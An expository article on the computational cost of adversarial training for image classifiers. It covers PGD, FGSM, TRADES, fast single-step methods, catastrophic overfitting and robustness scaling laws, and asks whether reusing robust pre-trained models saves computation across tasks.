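# The cost of adversarial training, and whether robust pre-trained models reduce it for downstream tasks

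## What adversarial training is and what it means to reuse a robust model

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. At every training step, an algorithm attacks the current network by altering its inputs, and the network then learns from the altered inputs. This multiplies the computation needed for training, and developers normally have to repeat the process for each task, as Kumano (2026) notes in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. One proposed remedy is to use a lot of computation to train a single robust model on a large general dataset, then adapt it to many tasks with little further computation. Whether this saves computation overall depends on what adversarial training does to a model and how much of that effect remains after adaptation.

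Most of the research is on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The definitions below apply to these classifiers.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a picture that GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, classified as a panda. They then moved the pixel values up or down by a fixed amount, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The classification changed from panda, with 57.7% confidence, to gibbon, with 99.3% (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018, repeats these figures). The two pictures look the same to a person. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) had already named such inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

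Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small change matters. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n values by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, while the shift in each value stays invisible. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has about 150,000 values. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way.

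An attacker free to change a picture without limit could simply swap it for another one. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a stated set of permitted changes, the threat model. The usual choice is

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\},$$

where δ is the perturbation (the altered picture minus the original), ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ₚ is a way of measuring the size of δ. The altered picture must also remain a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1.

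Three norms are common. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests with typical budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity, 2.0 for l2 and 75 for l1. The l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to four of its 255 brightness levels. The l2 budget is enough to turn only four values all the way from black to white, and the l1 budget is enough to turn 75.

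These sets overlap, but none contains another. On a 224×224 colour image, a perturbation that uses the full l-infinity budget on every value has an l2 length of about 6, three times the l2 budget. Changing just four values from black to white fits within the l2 budget but exceeds the l-infinity limit many times over. A guarantee under one norm therefore does not carry over to another, and anyone who reuses a robust model also takes on the threat model its makers chose.

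Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely, and keep the budget ε small enough that the correct label should not change. Robustness of this kind is necessary but not sufficient, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *RobustBench*. A model could pass every such test and still fail on a rotated picture or one with shifted colours.

### The min-max objective

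Standard training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, the loss L being a number that is high when the network's prediction is far from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

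Here x is an input, y its label, 𝒟 the data distribution, and f_θ the network. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the network fixed and searches for the permitted perturbation that most increases the loss on a single input. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. If the perturbation budget is zero, the inner maximisation disappears, leaving standard training.

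If the worst-case loss on an input is close to zero, no permitted perturbation of that input can fool the network. This guarantee requires solving the inner problem exactly, which is infeasible in practice for a large network because the loss has many separate peaks within the permitted set. Training uses an approximate attack instead.

The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with the panda:

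$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each input value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM ignores the gradient's magnitude and moves every value in that direction by the full budget in one step. This is the most damaging perturbation in the l-infinity set for a linear classifier such as logistic regression, but it may not be for a deep network, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss after a step that large.

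Projected gradient descent, or PGD-K, takes K smaller steps and measures the gradient afresh before each:

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{k}),y)\big)\Big), \qquad k = 0,\dots,K-1.$$

The starting point δ⁰ is zero or a random permitted perturbation, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any perturbation outside the permitted set to the nearest point in the set. Under the l-infinity norm, this means clipping each value of the perturbation to the range from −ε to ε. A typical setting, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), is ten steps of 2/255 with ε set to 8/255. Four steps can take an input value from its original level to the limit, and eight can take it from one limit to the other, so the attack can reverse a bad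 early move.

In each step of adversarial training, the program draws a batch of training images, runs the K attack steps against the network with its parameters fixed, computes the loss on the altered images and updates the parameters to reduce it. The update changes the network slightly, so the program has to make new adversarial examples for the next batch instead of reusing a stored set made against the old parameters. Every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and these passes account for most of the extra computation.

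### TRADES

The min-max objective trains on altered inputs alone and has no setting for how much performance on unaltered ones to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation that errors under attack come in two kinds. Some inputs the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted perturbation can carry them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each kind. In the form now common, the loss on one input is

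$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of predicted probabilities lies from another. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second is a penalty for predictions that change under attack, whether or not they were correct to begin with, and a larger β buys robustness at the expense of accuracy on unaltered inputs. Since the penalty does not involve the label, unlabelled images can contribute to it. One practical detail follows from the formula: at δ = 0 the two predictions coincide and the gradient of the divergence is zero, so the attack has to begin from a slightly noisy copy of the input or it would never move.

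Zhang and colleagues also give a small example of why such a dial might be needed. Let the input be a number between 0 and 1, and let the correct label flip from one stripe to the next, with each stripe exactly as wide as the attack budget ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. No classifier does best on both unaltered and attacked inputs. The example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but its stripes are deliberately narrow, so it doesn't show how much they conflict on real photographs.

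### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing that share exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. A reported robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the dataset, the threat model and the attack used.

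Many published defences worked only by making gradients useless to the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) broke them with attacks that worked around this. Adversarial training held up under the same scrutiny, so it became the reference method.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make such failures easier to catch. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident, and the other maximizes a loss that stays the same when the network's raw scores are all multiplied by the same positive factor. The third attack, FAB, looks for the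 smallest perturbation that changes the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so hiding the gradients does not defend against it. Each attack runs only on the inputs on which the earlier ones failed, and an input counts as robust if all four fail.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It fixes the l-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small images, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. If another attack finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard lists that figure too. Its library of downloadable robust models is one source of candidates for reuse. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that RobustBench includes no ordinary models, so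 a reader cannot tell from the leaderboard how much clean accuracy the robust ones have lost.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the routes to a robust model

Outside robustness research, most people adapt a pre-trained model, which has already learned from a large general dataset, rather than train a network from scratch for each new task. They keep the backbone, which turns an input into features, a list of numbers that summarises it. They then add a new final classifier, usually a single linear layer, for the classes of the downstream task.

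Adaptation methods differ in how much of the model they change. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Linear probing trains only the new classifier and leaves the backbone frozen. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains either a small fraction of the existing parameters or a small set of added ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for instance, freezes a large weight matrix and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. With a rank-8 correction to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

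Training fewer parameters does not always reduce computation much, especially in adversarial training. With unaltered images, linear probing can run each image through the frozen backbone once and store the features. In adversarial training, every attack step needs the gradient with respect to the input, which requires backpropagating through the whole backbone even though its parameters stay fixed.

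A developer can try to get a robust model for a downstream task in three ways. The first is to run adversarial training from scratch on the task's data. The second is to fine-tune a robust pre-trained model on unaltered inputs only (clean fine-tuning), in the hope that its robustness carries over. The third is to start from a pre-trained model, robust or ordinary, and run adversarial training on the downstream task (adversarial fine-tuning).

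| Route | Starting point | Attacks during pre-training | Attacks during downstream training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch | Random parameters | No pre-training | Yes |
| Clean fine-tuning of a robust model | Robust pre-trained model | Yes | No |
| Adversarial fine-tuning of a robust model | Robust pre-trained model | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary model | Ordinary pre-trained model | No | Yes |

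Clean fine-tuning of a robust model could save the most compute, since the attacks are run only once, before anyone has chosen a downstream task. But it also does the least to preserve robustness, because the downstream loss doesn't penalise losing it. Kumano studies an even lighter variant, in which the model learns a new task from labelled examples in its input and no parameters change. Adversarial fine-tuning protects robustness better but requires attacks in every downstream training step. It can also start from an ordinary model, which matters in practice because most available models are not robust. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is true of nearly all widely used models in public repositories, and that robust pre-training is compute-intensive and less common.

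The question of cost has two parts. The first is what robustness requires, which includes computation for the attacks, any larger models and datasets, and some loss of clean accuracy. The second is which of these costs go away when many tasks share one robust model. Clean fine-tuning removes the attacks from downstream training, but a task may still inherit the backbone's loss of accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning still generates attacks, so it can save computation only if starting from a robust model shortens training. Either way, the robust pre-training itself takes computation, so the total falls only if enough tasks reuse the model. The savings also depend on the baseline, which in practice is often an ordinary pre-trained model that is already available to download.

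## Why each training step costs more, and attempts to make it cheaper

Counting passes through the network shows how much computation the attack adds to each training step. A forward pass turns a batch of images into predictions. A backward pass then works from the loss back towards the input, calculating two gradients in each layer. It carries the gradient with respect to the layer's input back to the previous layer, and the optimiser uses the gradient with respect to the layer's weights to update them. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, calculating each gradient takes a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass. So if a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, a backward pass takes 2 and a standard training step takes 3.

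An attack step needs only the gradient with respect to the image, so it can skip the weight gradients and costs 2 units. PGD-K takes K such steps, and an ordinary training step on the altered images follows:

$$C_{\text{PGD-}K} = 2K + 3.$$

Some software computes the weight gradients during the attack and discards them. Each attack step then takes 3 units, and the total is 3K + 3.

| Attack steps K | Cost if the attack skips weight gradients | Cost if it does not |
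|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 3 units | 3 units |
| 1 | 5 units (1.7 times standard) | 6 units (2 times) |
| 7 | 17 units (5.7 times) | 24 units (8 times) |
| 10 | 23 units (7.7 times) | 33 units (11 times) |

Measured training times fall between the values given by the two formulas. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a large classifier on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes to train with standard training and 5,418 minutes with PGD-7, or 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, PGD-2 took 2.5 times as long as standard training, and PGD-7 6.4 times as long.

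Published multipliers differ mainly because researchers use different numbers of attack steps. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that PGD-K, which uses K attack steps, takes about K + 1 times as much compute as standard training. They give a general range of 3 to 30 times, which corresponds to 2 to 29 attack steps. Researchers also measure compute differently. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) counts only backward passes, which gives multipliers of 2, 3 and 4 for attacks of one, two and three steps. If the count includes forward passes and the attack skips the weight gradients, which makes its backward passes use less compute than a training step's, the multipliers are 1.7, 2.3 and 3.

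The loss function also affects how much compute each training step takes. Bartoldson and colleagues arrive at nine times for a ten-step attack because they train with TRADES, which compares predictions on altered and unaltered images. Their ten attack steps take 20 units, plus 1 for a forward pass to get the predictions on the unaltered images. Computing the loss takes 2 units for a forward pass on each version of the images, and the backward pass through both takes 4. The total is 27 units, against 3 for a standard training step. Without TRADES it would be 23, so TRADES adds 17% by this count. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, put the increase at 30% for one attack step and 8% for ten. The percentage falls because TRADES adds the same amount of work however many steps the attack has.

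Most recent recipes also keep a running average of the network's weights during training and use it as the final model. This takes very little computation, which makes it one of the least demanding ways to improve robustness. The GPU has to hold a second set of weights, but much of its memory holds intermediate results, so total memory use rises by less than the doubling that Debenedetti and colleagues count. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the small network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Averaging raised peak memory from 1.30 to 1.39 gigabytes and training time by 1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.3% to 50.5%.

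Parallel hardware helps less than it might because the attack steps must run in order. Each step computes the gradient at the point the previous step reached, and the weight update has to wait for the last step. Extra GPUs can share the images in a batch, but every batch still needs K + 1 rounds of forward and backward passes in sequence, so a ten-step attack needs eleven rounds where standard training needs one.

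### How the multiplier compounds

The cost of a whole training run is roughly

$$C_{\text{run}} \approx F \times N \times E \times (2K+3),$$

where F is the computation for one forward pass on one image, N is the number of images in the training set and E is the number of epochs, or passes over that set. Because the factors multiply, any increase in model size, data or training time also applies to the attack.

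Debenedetti and colleagues tested networks that needed between 10.5 and 77.6 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs) for a forward pass, and compared training for 100 and 400 epochs. With standard training, the largest network trained for 400 epochs takes about 30 times as much computation as the smallest trained for 100. Adding a ten-step attack to the larger run raises its computation to between 230 and 325 times that of the smaller run without an attack.

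They report that training one large network for 400 epochs with ten-step TRADES takes more than 16 days on four Nvidia V100 GPUs, or over 1,500 GPU-hours, for a classifier of images 32 pixels wide. Going by the multipliers above, the same schedule without attacks would take one to two days. Debenedetti and colleagues say they did not repeat their runs because of the computation required, so they have no confidence intervals.

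Training on more data also takes more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust model processed 500 million synthetic images during training, 10,000 times the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set, and the run took over 10²¹ FLOPs.

### Reusing gradients: Free adversarial training and YOPO

The obvious way to save computation is to use fewer attack steps. The first attempt at ImageNet scale, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), trained a network on 50 machines with single-step attacks. Under a single-step attack with a budget of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 75%, compared with 27% for an ordinary network. Under an iterative attack with the same budget, it was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary network, so the training gave almost no protection against the iterative attack. In the same paper, training with iterative attacks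 took more computation and brought no benefit.

Mądry and colleagues then showed that multi-step training does work on small images, and researchers turned to getting the same result for less. Free adversarial training, by Shafahi and colleagues, starts from the fact that a backward pass for the weights already computes nearly everything an attack step needs. Carrying it one layer further, to the pixels, gives the gradient with respect to the image as well. Each iteration uses one backward pass for two updates:

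$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big),$$

where τ is the learning rate. One iteration improves the perturbation by only one step, so the algorithm trains on the same batch m times in a row, then moves on. To keep the total number of iterations the same as in standard training, it divides the number of epochs by m.

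On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes, almost the same as standard training and about a seventh of the time for PGD-7. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for PGD-7, and clean accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% for PGD-7. With m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.9%. The method also made adversarial training on ImageNet feasible in about two days on one machine with four GPUs, whereas earlier groups had used 53 or 128 GPUs.

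The saving comes with two compromises. The weights change between attack steps, so the perturbation is always slightly out of date. The perturbation for a new batch also starts from the one left over from the previous batch, which was computed for different images.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, a different team from the designers of TRADES, published another shortcut a month later. Their method, YOPO, splits the network into its first layer, f₀, and everything after it. By the chain rule,

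$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta),$$

where p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p takes a full forward and backward pass, but the other factor involves only the first layer. YOPO-m-n therefore computes p once, holds it fixed for n cheap updates of the perturbation, and then computes it afresh. It does this m times, adds up the weight gradients from the m full passes and updates the weights once. YOPO-5-2, for example, updates the perturbation ten times, like PGD-10, but needs only five full passes.

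The fixed p becomes less accurate as the perturbation moves, so n has to stay small. On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, Zhang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to PGD training in a fifth to a quarter of the GPU time. They also point out that Free is nearly the same algorithm as YOPO with n = 1, apart from when it updates the weights. The two also perform similarly. When Shafahi and colleagues matched YOPO's network and batch size, Free reached 48.03% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with YOPO's best published figure of 47.98%.

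### FGSM from a random starting point

In Free, every perturbation after the first starts from a nonzero value. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, guessed that this was why Free worked where plain FGSM had failed. If so, training could use a single attack step without replaying batches. Their method draws a random starting perturbation with values between −ε and ε, takes one FGSM step of size 1.25ε, clips the result to that range and trains on the perturbed inputs. An epoch takes about as much computation as two epochs of standard training.

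On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, FGSM training from a zero start ended with a robust accuracy of 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Using a random start raised this to 44.0% with a step size of ε and 46.1% with a step size of 1.25ε. On ImageNet at 4/255, random-start FGSM took 12 hours on four consumer GPUs and reached 30.2%, while Free took 52 hours and reached 31.1%.

When Wong and colleagues used the same modern training techniques for both methods, PGD-7 reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, and FGSM with random initialisation reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. They concluded that FGSM with random initialisation is as effective as PGD training, but their results show only that it matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD-7.

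Training a network to 45% robust accuracy took 6 minutes, compared with more than 80 hours for the original PGD code on the same hardware. But a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic had already cut PGD-7's training time to 17.5 minutes. Attacks that need less computation account for only the remaining factor of 2.8.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The 0.00% from a zero start is an example of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but stays robust to the single-step attack used in training. Wong and colleagues also triggered it with a step of 2ε from a random start, and found that some learning-rate schedules and training lengths made it more likely.

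Neither the training loss nor clean accuracy reveals the collapse, so detecting it takes a stronger attack. Wong and colleagues periodically run PGD on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy falls. With this check, their zero-start run reached 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71% clean accuracy because training ended early. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, defines collapse more strictly: validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%. The check must also use enough PGD steps, because one collapsed network still had 86% accuracy under PGD-3 but failed under PGD-10.

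Researchers disagree about the cause. Wong and colleagues suspected that the perturbations lacked variety, because FGSM from zero moves each value by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) rejected this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They argue that FGSM treats the loss as linear over the whole step, and that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. This would explain why a step of 2ε fails, since clipping leaves every value at the limit again. It would also mean that FGSM with a random start should do poorly at larger budgets, and at 16/255 they found that it reached 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10 training.

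A third account compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the single-step perturbation as a trigger that the network learns to recognise instead of the image's real features. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2016 and called it label leaking. Their networks sometimes classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and the network could infer the label from the pattern. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are harder to predict.

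Pan saved both the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 when the directions match, fell from 0.82 to zero. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44–46% throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness, so minimising the training loss does little to move the weights back.

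These accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of the same failure. The loss stops being close to linear around each image, the single-step attack then points in a useless direction, and the network in effect trains on unaltered images. Pan's measurements explain why the network doesn't recover, but they explain less about why the failure begins.

The remedies act at different points in this process. *SORA* (2026) sorts many of them into randomisation, regularisation and adaptive step sizes. N-FGSM, the best-known randomised method after Wong and colleagues', draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget and leaves out the clipping. GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, is a regulariser that penalises the loss of linearity directly. It adds to the training loss a multiple of

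$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y),\ \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big),$$

where η is random noise within the budget. The term is zero when the gradients at the image and at the nearby point have the same direction, as they would if the loss were linear. But minimising it means differentiating an expression that already contains gradients, which uses up much of the time that the single-step attack saved.

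### Single-step training against PGD in 2026

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty methods under the same conditions. They trained networks of ResNet-18 size from scratch for 100 epochs, with no extra data and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives training time and accuracy under AutoAttack for a selection of the methods. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide.

| Method | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 minutes | Tiny-ImageNet robust accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet minutes |
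|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 476 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.3% | 116 | 17.0% | 476 |
| Free | 44.3% | 33 | 13.5% | 138 |
| FGSM with random initialisation | 43.1% | 32 | 16.3% | 135 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 | 17.9% | 599 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 | 18.8% | 136 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 191 |

Pan and Yao also used weight averaging with the single-step methods, so the first row is the fair comparison. The pioneering methods have fallen behind. Free is more than six points below PGD on both datasets. FGSM with random initialisation is also weaker than PGD, and it is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three CIFAR-10 runs. GradAlign is more robust than either, but on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer than PGD and scored lower. N-FGSM came within about a point of GradAlign on both datasets in roughly a third of the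 time or less. The benchmark doesn't include YOPO, so how it compares now is less clear.

LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, takes about 40% as long as PGD. It comes within half a point of PGD on CIFAR-10 and matches it on Tiny-ImageNet. Removing label information is consistent with the idea that the perturbation reveals the label.

The benchmark favors unstable methods because Pan and Yao keep the version of the network from each run that has the highest validation accuracy under PGD-10. A network that collapses late in training is therefore scored at its best epoch. Plain FGSM from a zero start scores 37.3% on CIFAR-10 this way, although it collapsed around epoch 20 in Pan's runs under the same protocol.

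The strongest single-step results come from Pan, who replaces the current weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its best, and adds a loss that keeps the network's outputs on altered and unaltered images close together. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5% on CIFAR-10, the same as PGD with weight averaging. It was 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 26.9% and 19.8% for PGD. A run took 1.05 hours, about half as long as PGD.

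The evidence for the reset is weaker than those figures might suggest. It never fired on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it fired in only one of four runs. In that run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch and reduced final accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. In another test, a run collapsed on the test images while validation accuracy stayed high, so the check would have missed it. Pan helped design both LIET and the benchmark, so independent replication would make the ranking more convincing.

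Single-step training has also come close to multi-step training against sparse attacks, which can change only a few pixels but by any amount. The single-step method in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) came within 2.5% of the accuracy of 20-step TRADES in less than a sixth of the running time.

For small networks and small images, a good single-step method now gives roughly the robustness of PGD in a third to a half of the time. By the count above, though, each training step still takes 1.7 to 2 times as much computation as a standard one, and larger networks, more data and longer schedules multiply that computation as before. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) point out in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* that memory is a separate problem, because single-step methods still update every parameter. Their method updates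 about 5% of the parameters, which saves memory but not FLOPs.

All the training methods compared here also start from random weights and produce a classifier for one dataset, so a developer with ten tasks has to run the attacks and watch for a collapse ten times. Starting from a pre-trained model may make a collapse less likely, since *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM is surprisingly stable in fine-tuning.

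## How much robustness more computation buys

When attacks take less computation, a developer can train a larger network, use more images or train for longer. Two groups fitted curves to hundreds of training runs on CIFAR-10 and found that robustness grows slowly with computation. A third made a few very large runs on ImageNet and raised the robustness record by more than eleven points. The size of the gain matters for reuse, because a shared model that takes a lot of computation to train makes sense only if that computation produces robustness that developers of single tasks could not reach on their own.

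### A power law with a very small exponent

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU-hours. The networks had between 36 and 266 million parameters and trained against attacks of one to ten steps, with or without TRADES and with or without a million synthetic images. The researchers then divided the range of training computation into 19 equal bins, kept the best AutoAttack accuracy in each bin, and fitted a power law:

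$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\alpha}, \qquad C = 50.86, \quad \alpha = 0.01.$$

Under this fit, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023. A network at 60% accuracy, about the best in the study, would rise to 61.4%. Doubling the computation would add 0.4 of a point, and reaching 70% would take about five million times the computation. The electricity bill grows almost in proportion to the computation, with an exponent of 0.95.

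The factor of five million is unreliable because the exponent has only one significant figure. Any value from 0.005 to 0.015 rounds to 0.01. Across that range, a tenfold increase in computation adds between 0.7 and 2.1 points, and the factor needed to reach 70% varies from about 30,000 to more than 20 trillion. The fit also rests on 19 data points that span two orders of magnitude, and it explains 76% of their variance. It is good evidence that returns were small within the range tested, but it can't reliably predict returns far beyond that range.

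Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier work. One published recipe trains a 266-million-parameter network for 400 epochs with ten-step TRADES and a million synthetic images, and its inventors reported an AutoAttack accuracy of 63.58%. Debenedetti and colleagues followed the paper and its released code, checked their settings repeatedly, and got 59.92%. Under their power law, closing that 3.7-point gap with more computation would take nearly 400 times as much. Some unidentified difference between two versions of the same recipe therefore affected accuracy more than varying computation across the study's whole range.

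A single exponent also doesn't show how a run uses its computation. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a second model that predicts a network's robust accuracy from its training settings, and it predicted well on runs that were not used to fit it. The most useful settings for prediction were synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters. Robust accuracy depended heavily on the choice of loss and on weight averaging when training used no synthetic images. In runs with synthetic images, those choices mattered less, size mattered more, and accuracy rose faster with computation. The study could explore this effect only to a limited extent, because its million synthetic images were only 20 times CIFAR-10's own training set.

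### A formula for model size, data and data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues studied the effect of more computation at a much larger scale. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, so that a network almost never saw the same image twice. The images came from seven generators. They measured each generator's quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and equals zero when they match. The FIDs ranged from 1.65 for the best generator to 35.5 for the worst. The study took 238 training runs and more than 10²² FLOPs.

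With the fitted constants filled in, their main formula for the loss under attack is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. Poor images do harm in two places: they raise the floor, and they reduce what each additional image can contribute. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the constants to four generators, and the formula then predicted the losses on two others. It fits the seventh and worst generator badly, so they also built a more complicated version that covers all seven.

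L is a TRADES loss, and a straight line converts it to robust accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 125.75\% - 74.96\% \times L.$$

The largest run used a network of 366 million parameters and 500 million training images with an FID of about 1.65. For this run, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which the line converts to a predicted accuracy of 73.7%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The formula is slightly less accurate than this match suggests, because it predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about a percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

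A larger network or more images can therefore reduce only 0.134 of the predicted loss in that run, less than a fifth of the total. Each tenfold increase in computation, split in the best way between the two, removes about 24% of the reducible loss that remains. Ten times the computation would raise the record from 73.7% to about 76%, and a hundred times would raise it to about 78%. The gain is still only about two points per tenfold increase, though it is larger than Debenedetti and colleagues' fit gives and starts from a higher point.

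The best split follows from the cost of a run, which for these networks is close to

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D.$$

The usual estimate for a language model is 6ND. The constant is so much larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the picture, and because a ten-step attack with TRADES multiplies everything by nine. Minimising the loss for a fixed budget then gives

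$$N^{*} \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.48}, \qquad D^{*} \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.52}.$$

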